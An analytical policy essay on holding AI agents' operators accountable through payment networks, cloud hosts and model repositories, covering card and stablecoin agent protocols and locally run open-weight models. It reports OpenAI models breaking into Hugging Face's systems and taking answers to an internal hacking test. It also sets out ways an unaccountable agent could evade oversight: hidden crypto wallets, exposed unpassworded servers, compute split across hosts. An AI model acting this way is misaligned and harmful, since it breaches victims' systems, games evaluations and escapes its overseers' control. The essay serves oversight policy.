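The bill is mainly about agents inside an organisation's own network, such as one that an employee installed or that came with a supplier's software, rather than agents that visit a shop's website from a home computer. But a shared method of verifying who operates an agent could later help shops too. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, supports the bill for roughly that reason, and hopes that federal adoption will bring open standards for agent identity into use.

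Other federal bills place duties on the companies and people behind agents. Sabin describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would have independent bodies vet agent vendors, and another from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Liability would give a known operator a strong reason to be careful, but a victim would still have to find the operator. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

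Delaware's proposal would require companies run by AI agents to inform their counterparties. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage and a single person or entity would own. Such companies could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. They would have to hold enough capital, keep a log of their activities, and tell counterparties that they are test entities and how to complain. As Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it, the proposal would not require anyone to refuse an agent that stayed outside the trial.

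The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems binds the systems' providers rather than their counterparties, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that most agents probably fall outside it.

Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register, and requiring businesses to verify the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that failed to verify could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, where the stakes are high enough to justify the burden. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks.

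That exemption for people is attractive, but it weakens the duty on any website that cannot tell agents from people, because a business that served a disguised agent could plausibly say it believed it was serving a person.

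## How far payment companies reach

A credential requirement works best at a service that harmful projects need and that few companies provide. Payment is the obvious candidate, because most fraud aims to get money and banks already have to identify their customers. But an agent that spends money depends on different companies than an agent that collects it, and an agent with cryptocurrency may not need a bank.

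### One purchase by card

Suppose Ines, whose agent overbooked the hotel in Porto, has it buy a €90 suitcase. The agent enters her card number on a shop's checkout page. The shop's payment processor passes the details to the acquirer, the bank that collects card payments for the shop. The acquirer sends them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave Ines her card. The issuer checks her account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. Its answer goes back along the same route in a second or two. If it approves the payment, it sends the money later.

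| Party | Whom it has already identified | Where an agent credential could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Often nobody; it has a name, an address and a card number | The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare in front of it, checks the agent's signature |
| Processor and acquirer | The shop | They check a credential that arrives with the payment |
| Card network | The banks, and any agents it has enrolled | It checks the agent before giving it payment details |
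| Issuer | Ines | It considers the credential when deciding whether to approve |

Ines's bank knows who she is whether or not her agent has a credential, so her card makes her traceable much as a verified shop account would. But the bank doesn't know that software placed the order.

### How the protocols record consent

Visa and Mastercard have each built a system that identifies approved agents to shops and connects a purchase to the cardholder's instructions. Both systems have processed live purchases since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers.

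Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth, but only for agents Visa has approved, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Visa vets each agent before issuing its signing key, according to VentureBeat. Fintech News Singapore reports that the agent can also send signed details of what it intends to buy, whether the customer has an account at the shop, and how they will pay.

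Visa obtains the customer's consent through a wider programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce. The customer approves instructions for the purchase and sets up a passkey, a private key tied to their device. When the agent asks for payment details, Visa checks the agent's signature and supplies a token in place of the real card number.

Mastercard's Agent Pay requires less work from the shop. Mastercard says the shop needs no new code, because the company that delivers its web pages can check the agent through Web Bot Auth, and the agent then enters a token in the ordinary card fields. The token links the agent to a customer's account and to what the customer authorised.

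Mastercard has published *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification for a chain of signed records showing that an agent stayed within its user's instructions. If the user is present, the records confirm that the user approved the basket. According to The Paypers, if the agent is shopping alone, the shop gets enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation first.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records consent in signed "mandates". An Intent Mandate might let Ines's agent buy one cabin-sized suitcase for up to €100, provided the shop accepts returns. A Cart Mandate then covers a specific suitcase at €90. Ines can approve that cart herself or let the agent complete the purchase within her limits. If the agent bought a €400 suitcase, comparing the records would show the mistake.

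These records are little help in judging whether a purchase is harmful, because someone who buys a server for a scam can consent to the purchase as validly as Ines consents to hers.

### Whether an agent at home can enrol

Ines would struggle to enrol her agent with Visa. Visa requires an agent's provider to become an approved participant, register the agent, obtain several identifiers and pass certification before using its system for real purchases. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days.

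A provider can instead go through an "Agent Enabler", a company that connects to Visa on behalf of many providers. This would spare Ines much of the technical work, but the enabler's form still requires a company's legal name, website and principal place of business, along with either a business number, such as a VAT number, or details of the provider's relationship with an acquirer. A self-employed programmer might qualify, but most people who run a shopping agent at home would not.

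None of these requirements concerns the model's weights. A small company running a downloaded model on its own server could presumably enrol if it met the business and security conditions. A hobbyist like Ines faces an obstacle because Visa built the programme for businesses that offer agents to consumers, and she is both the business and the consumer.

Operators may soon have an easier way to identify themselves. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes Visa CLI, a trial tool that lets agents pay by card from a command line without an API key. If Visa opened such a tool to individuals, an operator could use their card as identification and skip the company registration. For now, Ines's agent can keep typing her card number into ordinary checkout pages, as long as shops don't recognise it as an agent or don't object.

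### Who pays for a disputed purchase

American law typically limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and as much as $500 on a debit card, if the cardholder gives the bank adequate notice. Network rules often reduce the limit to zero. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder and may then recover the money from the acquirer, and ultimately from the shop, through a procedure called a chargeback. The shop can defeat the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

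These rules do not clearly cover an agent's mistakes. If a cardholder tells an agent to buy one suitcase and it buys twenty, they authorised the agent but not that order. Under the ordinary law of agency, a person is bound by what their agent does within the authority they gave it, including any discretion the task implies. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had not yet applied this law to autonomous AI systems.

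A mandate would help settle such a dispute by showing how many suitcases the cardholder had authorized. The cardholder would have trouble disowning the order if the mandate covered all twenty, but the shop could hardly use a mandate for one to defend the other nineteen. An agent that types a card number into an ordinary page leaves no such record, so the shop is more likely to lose the dispute.

Shops therefore already have a financial reason to prefer agents with credentials, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects shops that lack proof of authorisation to block agents with their existing fraud controls. But like a shop's other self-interested reasons, this one doesn't extend to harm that agents do to third parties.

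### The banks behind email spam

Agents still make very few card purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that over the next year agent payments would remain very small compared with the rest of the business. *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that McInerney saw people using AI to choose products but not yet to pay for them. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value, which implies that the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

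Agents have made so few purchases that nobody can yet observe what happens when card companies refuse them on a large scale. The best evidence on payment as a bottleneck comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the message to the sale to find the easiest place to interrupt it.

Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the domain names and hosting behind the advertised shops, and made more than 100 purchases. The purchases revealed which banks were collecting the shops' money. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software the shops sold. Three of the 13 banks the team saw served the majority of the sales, according to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*.

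The team suggested that banks issuing cards to Americans could refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks that served spammers. With a modest number of undercover purchases, the blacklist of those banks could be updated much faster than sellers could find new ones, according to a passage quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*

The effect of closing a seller's card account depends on how quickly the seller can replace it. In a hypothetical case, investigators need seven days to find and close an account, and the seller needs 42 days to get another. The seller can then accept cards on 7 of every 49 days, or 14% of the time. If the seller can get a new account in two days, this rises to 7 of every 9 days, or 78%, even though the investigators work just as fast.

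*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied efforts to cut such sellers off from card payments. The researchers made hundreds of test purchases over two years, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Brand owners could use a test purchase to identify the account behind a counterfeit shop and then complain to the card network. Krebs on Security concluded from the data that brand owners could already suppress much of this trade, and that this might work far better than the tougher laws then before Congress.

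The sellers adapted, however, so the pressure raised the cost of taking cards but did not end the business. In a talk listed by USENIX (2016), McCoy described "bullet-proof" card-processing services that specialised in keeping such shops supplied with accounts. These services had become essential to the shops' profits as brand owners complained more. Sellers can also hinder investigations by refusing orders that look like test purchases.

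This is good evidence that payment can be a chokepoint, but only for people who collect money. The spammers were sellers, and each needed an acquirer that would accept them. An agent that runs a fake shop needs one too. A complaint to the card network could get its account closed without anyone knowing whether a person, a commercial model or a downloaded one ran the shop, so no agent credential would be necessary.

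An agent that only spends money is much harder to stop this way. It needs a working card from any of the world's many issuers, and its operator probably has one already. A bank can cancel that card once somebody reports a fraud, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how easily the operator could get another. The spam studies also didn't cover payments outside the card system.

### Paying with stablecoins

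An agent can avoid cards by paying in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most widely used system for this is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A payment works like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with a price and the web's code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused until then.
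3. The agent signs a permission to move that amount from its wallet and repeats the request.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the permission, posts the payment to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) and pays the network's fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

An agent can pay in cryptocurrency without anyone giving a name. A crypto wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which any software can generate, so an agent on a home computer can start paying as soon as someone sends it money. The chargeback rules that Davis Wright Tremaine describes have no equivalent for these payments, because nobody can reverse them.

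*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for under 10 cents, so a card fee could have exceeded the price. Developers use x402 to give agents a budget for computing power, web data and software tools.

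But a count of payments is easy to inflate. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base. They grouped wallets, mainly by who had first funded them, and checked whether the money left the group that sent it. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked group, which could be faked sales or a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% went to somebody outside any group they had identified.

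The facilitators pay the network fees, so inflating the number of payments costs the sender almost nothing. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

Two blockchain analysis companies have also tried to separate agents from other users. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, first excluded self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removed about half the money. It then applied a loose and a strict test for behaviour typical of an agent, such as paying varied amounts. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted more broadly, including every payment of the same technical form, even those unconnected to x402's facilitators.

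| Source | What it counted | Total | Estimate of the relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | Between $187,861 and $20.3 million reached independent parties |
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains, from May 2025 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | Between about $154,000 and $1.9 million came from agents |
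| Bitquery | Payments of the same form on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion | Agents probably paid somewhat more than $57,000 |

Most of Bitquery's $2.59 billion was people moving their own money between blockchains. Bitquery also gives $57,000 for agents, but describes it in one place as covering Base and Polygon together and in another as covering Polygon alone. Polygon alone is more likely, because a single wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents in 52 days, or about $92,000 in total, which is more than $57,000.

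The estimates differ because a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI model or a simple script sent a payment. Hodge's tests could miss an agent that buys the same service repeatedly at the same price. Even the higher estimates are tiny compared with ordinary online shopping.

There is also little to buy through x402. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but the payments for all of them went to 811 addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. An agent that loses access to cards can use x402 to buy some data and computing, but not yet most of what a card buys.

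### Where cryptocurrency meets a bank

Suppose Ines buys €50 of stablecoins and sends them to her agent. She will probably use an exchange, a company that converts between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. Exchanges that serve people in the United States or the European Union generally have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. The exchange therefore has Ines's name, and the public ledger shows the transfer to her agent's wallet. An investigator who starts with one of the agent's purchases can trace the money back to the exchange and ask who sent it.

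A seller that wants to turn its earnings into euros usually faces the same identity check. Between the two conversions, the money can pass through any number of wallets without one. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them directly may never use an exchange. People can also trade cryptocurrency for cash privately, or use an exchange that ignores the rules.

Companies other than exchanges have some control over these payments. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on x402 was in one stablecoin, USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, can block a wallet from sending or receiving it. That traps any USDC in the wallet, but someone has to identify the wallet first, and an operator who expects a block can keep moving the money into new wallets.

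Anyone can relay payments, so an agent's operator could replace a facilitator that refused to serve it far more easily than a spammer could replace a bank. Facilitators still look like another bottleneck because a few wallets do most of the relaying. Bitquery found that twenty wallets with a single source of funds relayed nine in ten payments of this kind on Base, but it could not work out who owned them.

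Banks would also need to change how they monitor transactions. Hodge points out that agent payments tend to be too small to trigger controls based on value and too numerous for controls based on counts. No person reviews each payment, so there is no natural point at which to ask for confirmation. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's wallet, but this is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most users don't register.

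### Trapped money and displacement

Cowen and Pearson think that money outside the regulated system is of limited use to an agent. The agent may accumulate it, but can't use it to buy property or enforce a contract, and can't safely leave it with an intermediary. The people who supply what agents need most, including computing power, hardware and energy, want ordinary money. Even a currency that agents invented would be worthless unless they could exchange it for such things.

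Hadfield and colleagues worry more about what happens before an agent tries to spend its money. If rules on ordinary payments become too strict, agents may move to cryptocurrency, which has no identity layer, little oversight and almost no barrier to entry. A rogue agent could do informal work and save up its earnings in hidden wallets.

Both could be right, since one claim is about spending money and the other about accumulating it. How far the money is trapped depends on what its holder wants to buy. A human fraudster usually has to convert the proceeds to cover living expenses such as rent, which an agent with no person behind it doesn't have. The one thing such an agent must buy is computing power, and if it can do so directly with stablecoins, it doesn't need to convert them. The x402 figures suggest that this market is still small, but they don't show how much computing power an agent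 could buy with cryptocurrency in other ways.

Displacement could leave investigators worse off. Suppose that 1,000 agents without credentials pay by card, and that banks can correctly name the person behind 900 of them. Card networks then demand a credential from every agent. In response, 400 operators enrol, 300 give up and 300 switch to stablecoins, where investigators can identify only 100 of them. The number of active agents that nobody can trace has doubled, from 100 to 200. These numbers are invented, and the number of untraceable agents would fall if few operators switched. Still, the risk is a reason to let people like Ines keep using their own cards, or at least to make enrolment easy for them before refusing their agents.

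Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers train models to avoid unregulated currencies, or to use cryptocurrency only on a person's explicit instruction. That might restrain an agent that misbehaves on its own. It would do little to stop a hostile operator, who could give the instruction or retrain a downloaded model to remove the restriction.

Card companies may become more involved in cryptocurrency payments than people in this debate assume. Visa and Mastercard joined the foundation that oversees x402 when it launched in July 2026, and Visa has been working with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402. Griffin and colleagues cite reports from June that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were building a joint stablecoin platform. If most shops came to accept stablecoins through companies like these, the companies could ask for credentials for those payments too. They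 would also gain considerable power over who can pay, a concentration that Griffin and colleagues consider a concern.

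## How far cloud hosts reach, and what runs on private hardware

An agent that no bank will serve still needs a computer to run on. Cowen and Pearson would therefore start requiring credentials at cloud hosts, which rent out computing power. A host has a longer relationship with its customers than a shop does, since it keeps an account open and sends regular bills. But it sees little of what a customer's machines are doing, and many useful models now run on privately owned computers.

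### What a host can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American hosts identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading AI model. Hosts already have much of the information they would need. They charge by the hour, so they know how many chips a customer has used and for how long. They also know the type of chip and how the chips are connected, because customers generally specify both when they order. From this, a host can estimate how much computation the customer has done without reading the customer's data.

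It is much harder for a host to tell what a customer's computation is for. Training a model and running one can both keep the same chips busy. The host can ask the customer, but it can't easily check the answer because confidentiality terms generally stop it from looking at the data. Some hosts also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the data. Egan and Heim suggest that the layout of the chips, and perhaps the pattern of network traffic, could help distinguish training a model from running one. Neither would show whether the model was summarising medical notes or writing scam emails.

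Large customers are easier for hosts to notice. One rented chip running for 30 days uses 720 chip-hours, about as much as a student might use on a project. A thousand machines with eight chips each use 5.76 million chip-hours in the same time, and the host's sales staff would probably have negotiated the order. Chan and colleagues therefore look to hosts mainly to oversee large deployments, which might involve vast numbers of agents. A host that found one could ask the customer for proof that the agents carried identifiers or kept logs.

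Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered ordinary agents. They excluded the use of trained models from its scope and suggested a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, an agent running constantly on one chip would take more than 2,800 years to spend that much.

An operator could evade a lower threshold more easily when running agents than when training a model. Developers prefer to train a model on one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Separate agents don't need to exchange anything, so an operator could rent 1,000 chips through 100 accounts at ten different hosts. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers similarly split their transactions into smaller ones. Egan and Heim suggest that hosts compare their customer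 lists, using cryptography that reveals only the names they have in common. Competition law might restrict such comparisons, and they wouldn't catch a customer who used a different name at each host.

Because a single agent's usage reveals so little, a rule aimed at small customers would have to rely on an identity check when they open an account. Egan and Heim touch on this in a footnote about an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power. They write that hosts should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

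### Identity checks on cloud customers

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed such a check in January of that year. American hosts would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account. They would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal defined a cloud service broadly, the law firm notes. The definition included any processing, storage or networking on which customers could run software of their choice, so a cheap server with no AI chips would have counted.

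The proposal seems to have stalled. On 29 April 2024, the last day for comments, the i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the department to reconsider. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the responses. There appears to be no final rule or formal withdrawal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, but not the one that calls for identity checks, which he had signed in 2021.

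American hosts therefore still seem to have no general duty to find out who their customers are, as when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023. They make some checks anyway because they want to be paid. A host learns a good deal about a company that negotiates a contract for thousands of chips. It may learn little more than an email address and a card number from somebody who rents one machine, and it relies on the card issuer to have checked that person's identity. The proposed rule would have required hosts to verify only foreign customers, although a host can hardly know who is foreign without asking everyone.

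A duty to check would also need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers also became more evasive.

### Renting a server for the agent's tools

An agent's model and its tools don't have to run on the same machine. Ines, the hobbyist whose agent overbooked the hotel, runs her model on her desktop computer, but she might still rent a server for a website that the agent maintains. Such a server needs no AI chips and can cost a few euros a month.

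| What the operator rents | What the host can see | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to run the model | Chip-hours, type of chip, layout and payment details | Stops the agent, unless the operator finds another host or owns suitable hardware |
| A server for a website or tool | A small bill, network traffic and anything the site publishes | Takes away the website or tool, but the agent keeps running |
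| Nothing | Nothing | No host is in a position to refuse |

An identity check at sign-up would cover Ines's server, which a threshold based on computing power would miss. A general check is therefore more useful against locally run agents than a check on AI chips alone.

For some harms, the cheap server may be the better place to intervene. If an agent runs a fake shop, the shop's pages are public, so a victim can report them and the host can take them down without knowing whether a person or an agent built the site, or where the model runs. As with spam sellers' card accounts, the effect depends on how quickly the operator can replace what they lose, and a website is probably quicker to replace. An agent that works through an existing email account and other people's websites doesn't need a server.

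### What fits on a home computer

Whether an operator has to rent chips depends mostly on memory. To run quickly, a model's weights should fit in the memory of the graphics cards that do the arithmetic. The space they need is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes:

30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB

1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

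Models often come with 16 bits per parameter, at which 30 billion parameters would take 60 GB. Quantisation compresses the model to four bits per parameter, or 15 GB, by rounding the numbers, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, according to *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026). The 16-bit version doesn't fit on it, but the compressed one does with 17 GB to spare, some of which the agent needs for the text it is working on.

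The largest open-weight models need far more, even with compression.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B (2025) | 22 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-30B (2025) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

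Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. This saves arithmetic but not much memory, because the model may use a different set for the next word. An operator can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, but the model will then run more slowly.

Few people have room for 44 graphics cards at home, but an organisation could house them. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, so the cards alone would cost less than $110,000. A company would more sensibly buy servers built for the purpose. Private hardware therefore includes much more than hobbyists' desktops, and an operator with money can run even the largest open-weight models without a cloud host.

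The same Epoch AI analysis estimated that the best models that fit on one such card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored about seven months earlier. The best closed model had reached 87% by July 2025.

This estimate is now well over a year old, and there seems to be no newer one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, had nothing more recent on consumer hardware in late November 2026. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that could run on a single server scored 10 points below. These figures only partly update the estimate, because Mozilla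 doesn't specify whether the single chip is a gaming card or a data-centre chip with more memory, and points don't convert directly into months.

The lag in practice may well be longer than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. A similar concern applies to open models in general, which *How far behind are open models?* found to be 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. Even Osman, who promotes local AI, forecast in 2026 that it would take about 18 months for a single RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model.

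Cloud hosts therefore have some power over the newest abilities, but lose it as small models improve. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December 2026, by Raschka's measure. If models for home computers are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed model, an ability reaches them roughly 3 to 9 months after it reaches the largest open-weight models. Until then, an operator who wants that ability has to rent chips or buy expensive hardware, though one satisfied with last year's abilities can already use a home computer. The two lags come from different years and tests, so this estimate is rough, and Osman's forecast would make the period longer.

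### Where open-weight models run

Nobody has counted how many open-weight agents run in the cloud and how many run at home. Each available figure covers a different part of the question.

Cloud market shares are the least useful evidence of how far cloud hosts reach. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a handful of companies dominated the market for computing power. But shares of cloud revenue usually cover everything hosts sell, from storage to website hosting, and don't show who is running an open-weight model.

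OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many model providers. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens through OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. The ranking leaves out requests sent directly to a developer such as OpenAI, and models that people run on their own machines. Token volume is also a poor guide to harm, since a successful fraud may need very few tokens.

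Internet scans give some idea of what people run on their own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), produced with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models locally, over 293 days of scanning. Nearly half advertised the ability to call tools, which an agent needs. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed versions used four bits. At four bits, models of that size take 4 to 7 GB, so many ordinary gaming computers could run them.

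SentinelLABS found 32% of the machines at the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and residential networks. A different classification put 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. A rule that applied only to the largest cloud companies would therefore miss most of these machines.

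The total is uncertain, however. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate count, found only 10,600 machines, many of them at cloud and hosting companies. SentinelLABS' total may be higher partly because it includes every machine seen over many months, even the 36% that appeared only once. If SentinelLABS identified machines by network address, it may also have counted some home computers more than once as their addresses changed. A core of about 23,000 machines produced most of its observations.

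Both scans also miss the people who matter most here, home users who keep Ollama's default setting. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, so a scanner can find it only if the owner has changed that setting. The scans also miss anyone who uses different software. They therefore can't show what share of self-hosted models runs at home. They mainly find machines whose owners have opened them to the internet, perhaps often by mistake.

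Those exposed machines give an agent another way around the cloud hosts. Many require no password, so a stranger can send requests to the model while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable machines that were online 87% of the time on average. An agent that every cloud host had refused could run its model on one of them without an account, payment or credential.

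### Model repositories as gatekeepers

A government could also act earlier, when an operator obtains the model. A repository such as Hugging Face deals only with the person who downloads the weights, not with the agent. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

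MacCarthy also quotes the usual reply, from the reporter Tony Peng, that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only legitimate users. The speed depends on the model's size. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, a 15 GB file takes 20 minutes to download, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed to 1,400 GB, would take about 31 hours. A repository therefore has slightly more influence over the largest models, which also need the most hardware. But large organisations have much faster connections, and one surviving copy is enough for others to start sharing the model again.

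A repository has the most influence before anyone has downloaded a model. Hugging Face could delay the spread of the weights by waiting for a safety assessment before publishing them. The developer would have to cooperate, because it could otherwise post the files on its own website or on a repository abroad.

Many large clouds offer a catalogue of models that they run for their customers, and they could remove a banned model from it. A customer who rents a bare machine and copies the weights onto it is harder to stop, because the host doesn't ordinarily see which model is running. The host could search for known files, but the customer could encrypt them or alter the weights slightly. Under a credential requirement, the host would only need to know who the customer was, not what they were running.

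MacCarthy thinks a ban on open models can be useful without being complete, which is also Broughel's view of counterparty rules. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them, though people with something to hide might. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is offshore, in data centres and companies that American law can't easily reach, and wants the United States to work with China to close it. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to countries with laxer rules. They recommended an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short.

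The offshore gap matters more for small projects than for large ones. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by leading American technology companies. An operator running a million agents would have a limited choice of data centres, and an agreement among a few governments could cover many of them. A single agent could run on almost any host. The Ollama machines that SentinelLABS found were on 4,032 separate networks, and those at small independent hosts tended to stay online for long periods.

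## Harms and operators outside the reach of counterparties

Hosts, banks and shops can refuse an agent because the agent or its operator comes to them for a service. Many victims can't refuse, because the agent harms them without needing their agreement, as when it breaks into a company's computers or makes a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl. A credential requirement protects these victims only if the agent also needs something from a business that asks for a credential.

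Scam victims are somewhere in between. Someone who sends their savings to a fake investment adviser does deal with the agent but believes it is a person, so they wouldn't think to ask for an agent's credential.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, is a clear example of a victim that was not a counterparty, although the models were not open-weight. According to OpenAI (2026), the models took the answers to an internal test of hacking ability from Hugging Face's production database. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

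The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers without permission. A rule about which customers a company may serve does little to stop this kind of intrusion.

The agents used other companies' services along the way, and a credential requirement could in principle have applied there. OpenAI lists free public tools, such as code-sharing sites, and four accounts on four other services, all with login details that had been publicly exposed. The operators of the free tools could have refused the agents if they had recognised them, but a duty to check is hardest to impose on sites that anyone can use without an account. The four accounts belonged to other people, so a check on the account holder would have found nothing wrong.

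Hugging Face also couldn't tell who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had gone to the police but did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity. The victim learned who was responsible because the operator kept records, checked them and admitted what had happened. If someone had run the same attack at home with a downloaded model, only that person would have had the records, and they could have chosen not to disclose them.

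### Harms that need no dealings, a few or many

Some harms require fewer dealings with businesses than others. An agent can write propaganda or generate images on a home computer without buying anything or logging in anywhere. No counterparty is involved until somebody wants to publish or sell the result.

Sexual images of children are the best-documented example. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that far more open-source video models became available in 2025. It also cautions that the count depends partly on where IWF's analysts look and what the public reports, so the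 increase doesn't precisely measure how much more people are making.

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders because the models run offline on ordinary computers and nobody moderates what they produce. It gives no figure for the share of images that come from such models. But its analysts have seen offenders advise one another against cloud-based models, and some forums ban members who try to use them, for fear that the company providing the model could identify its users.

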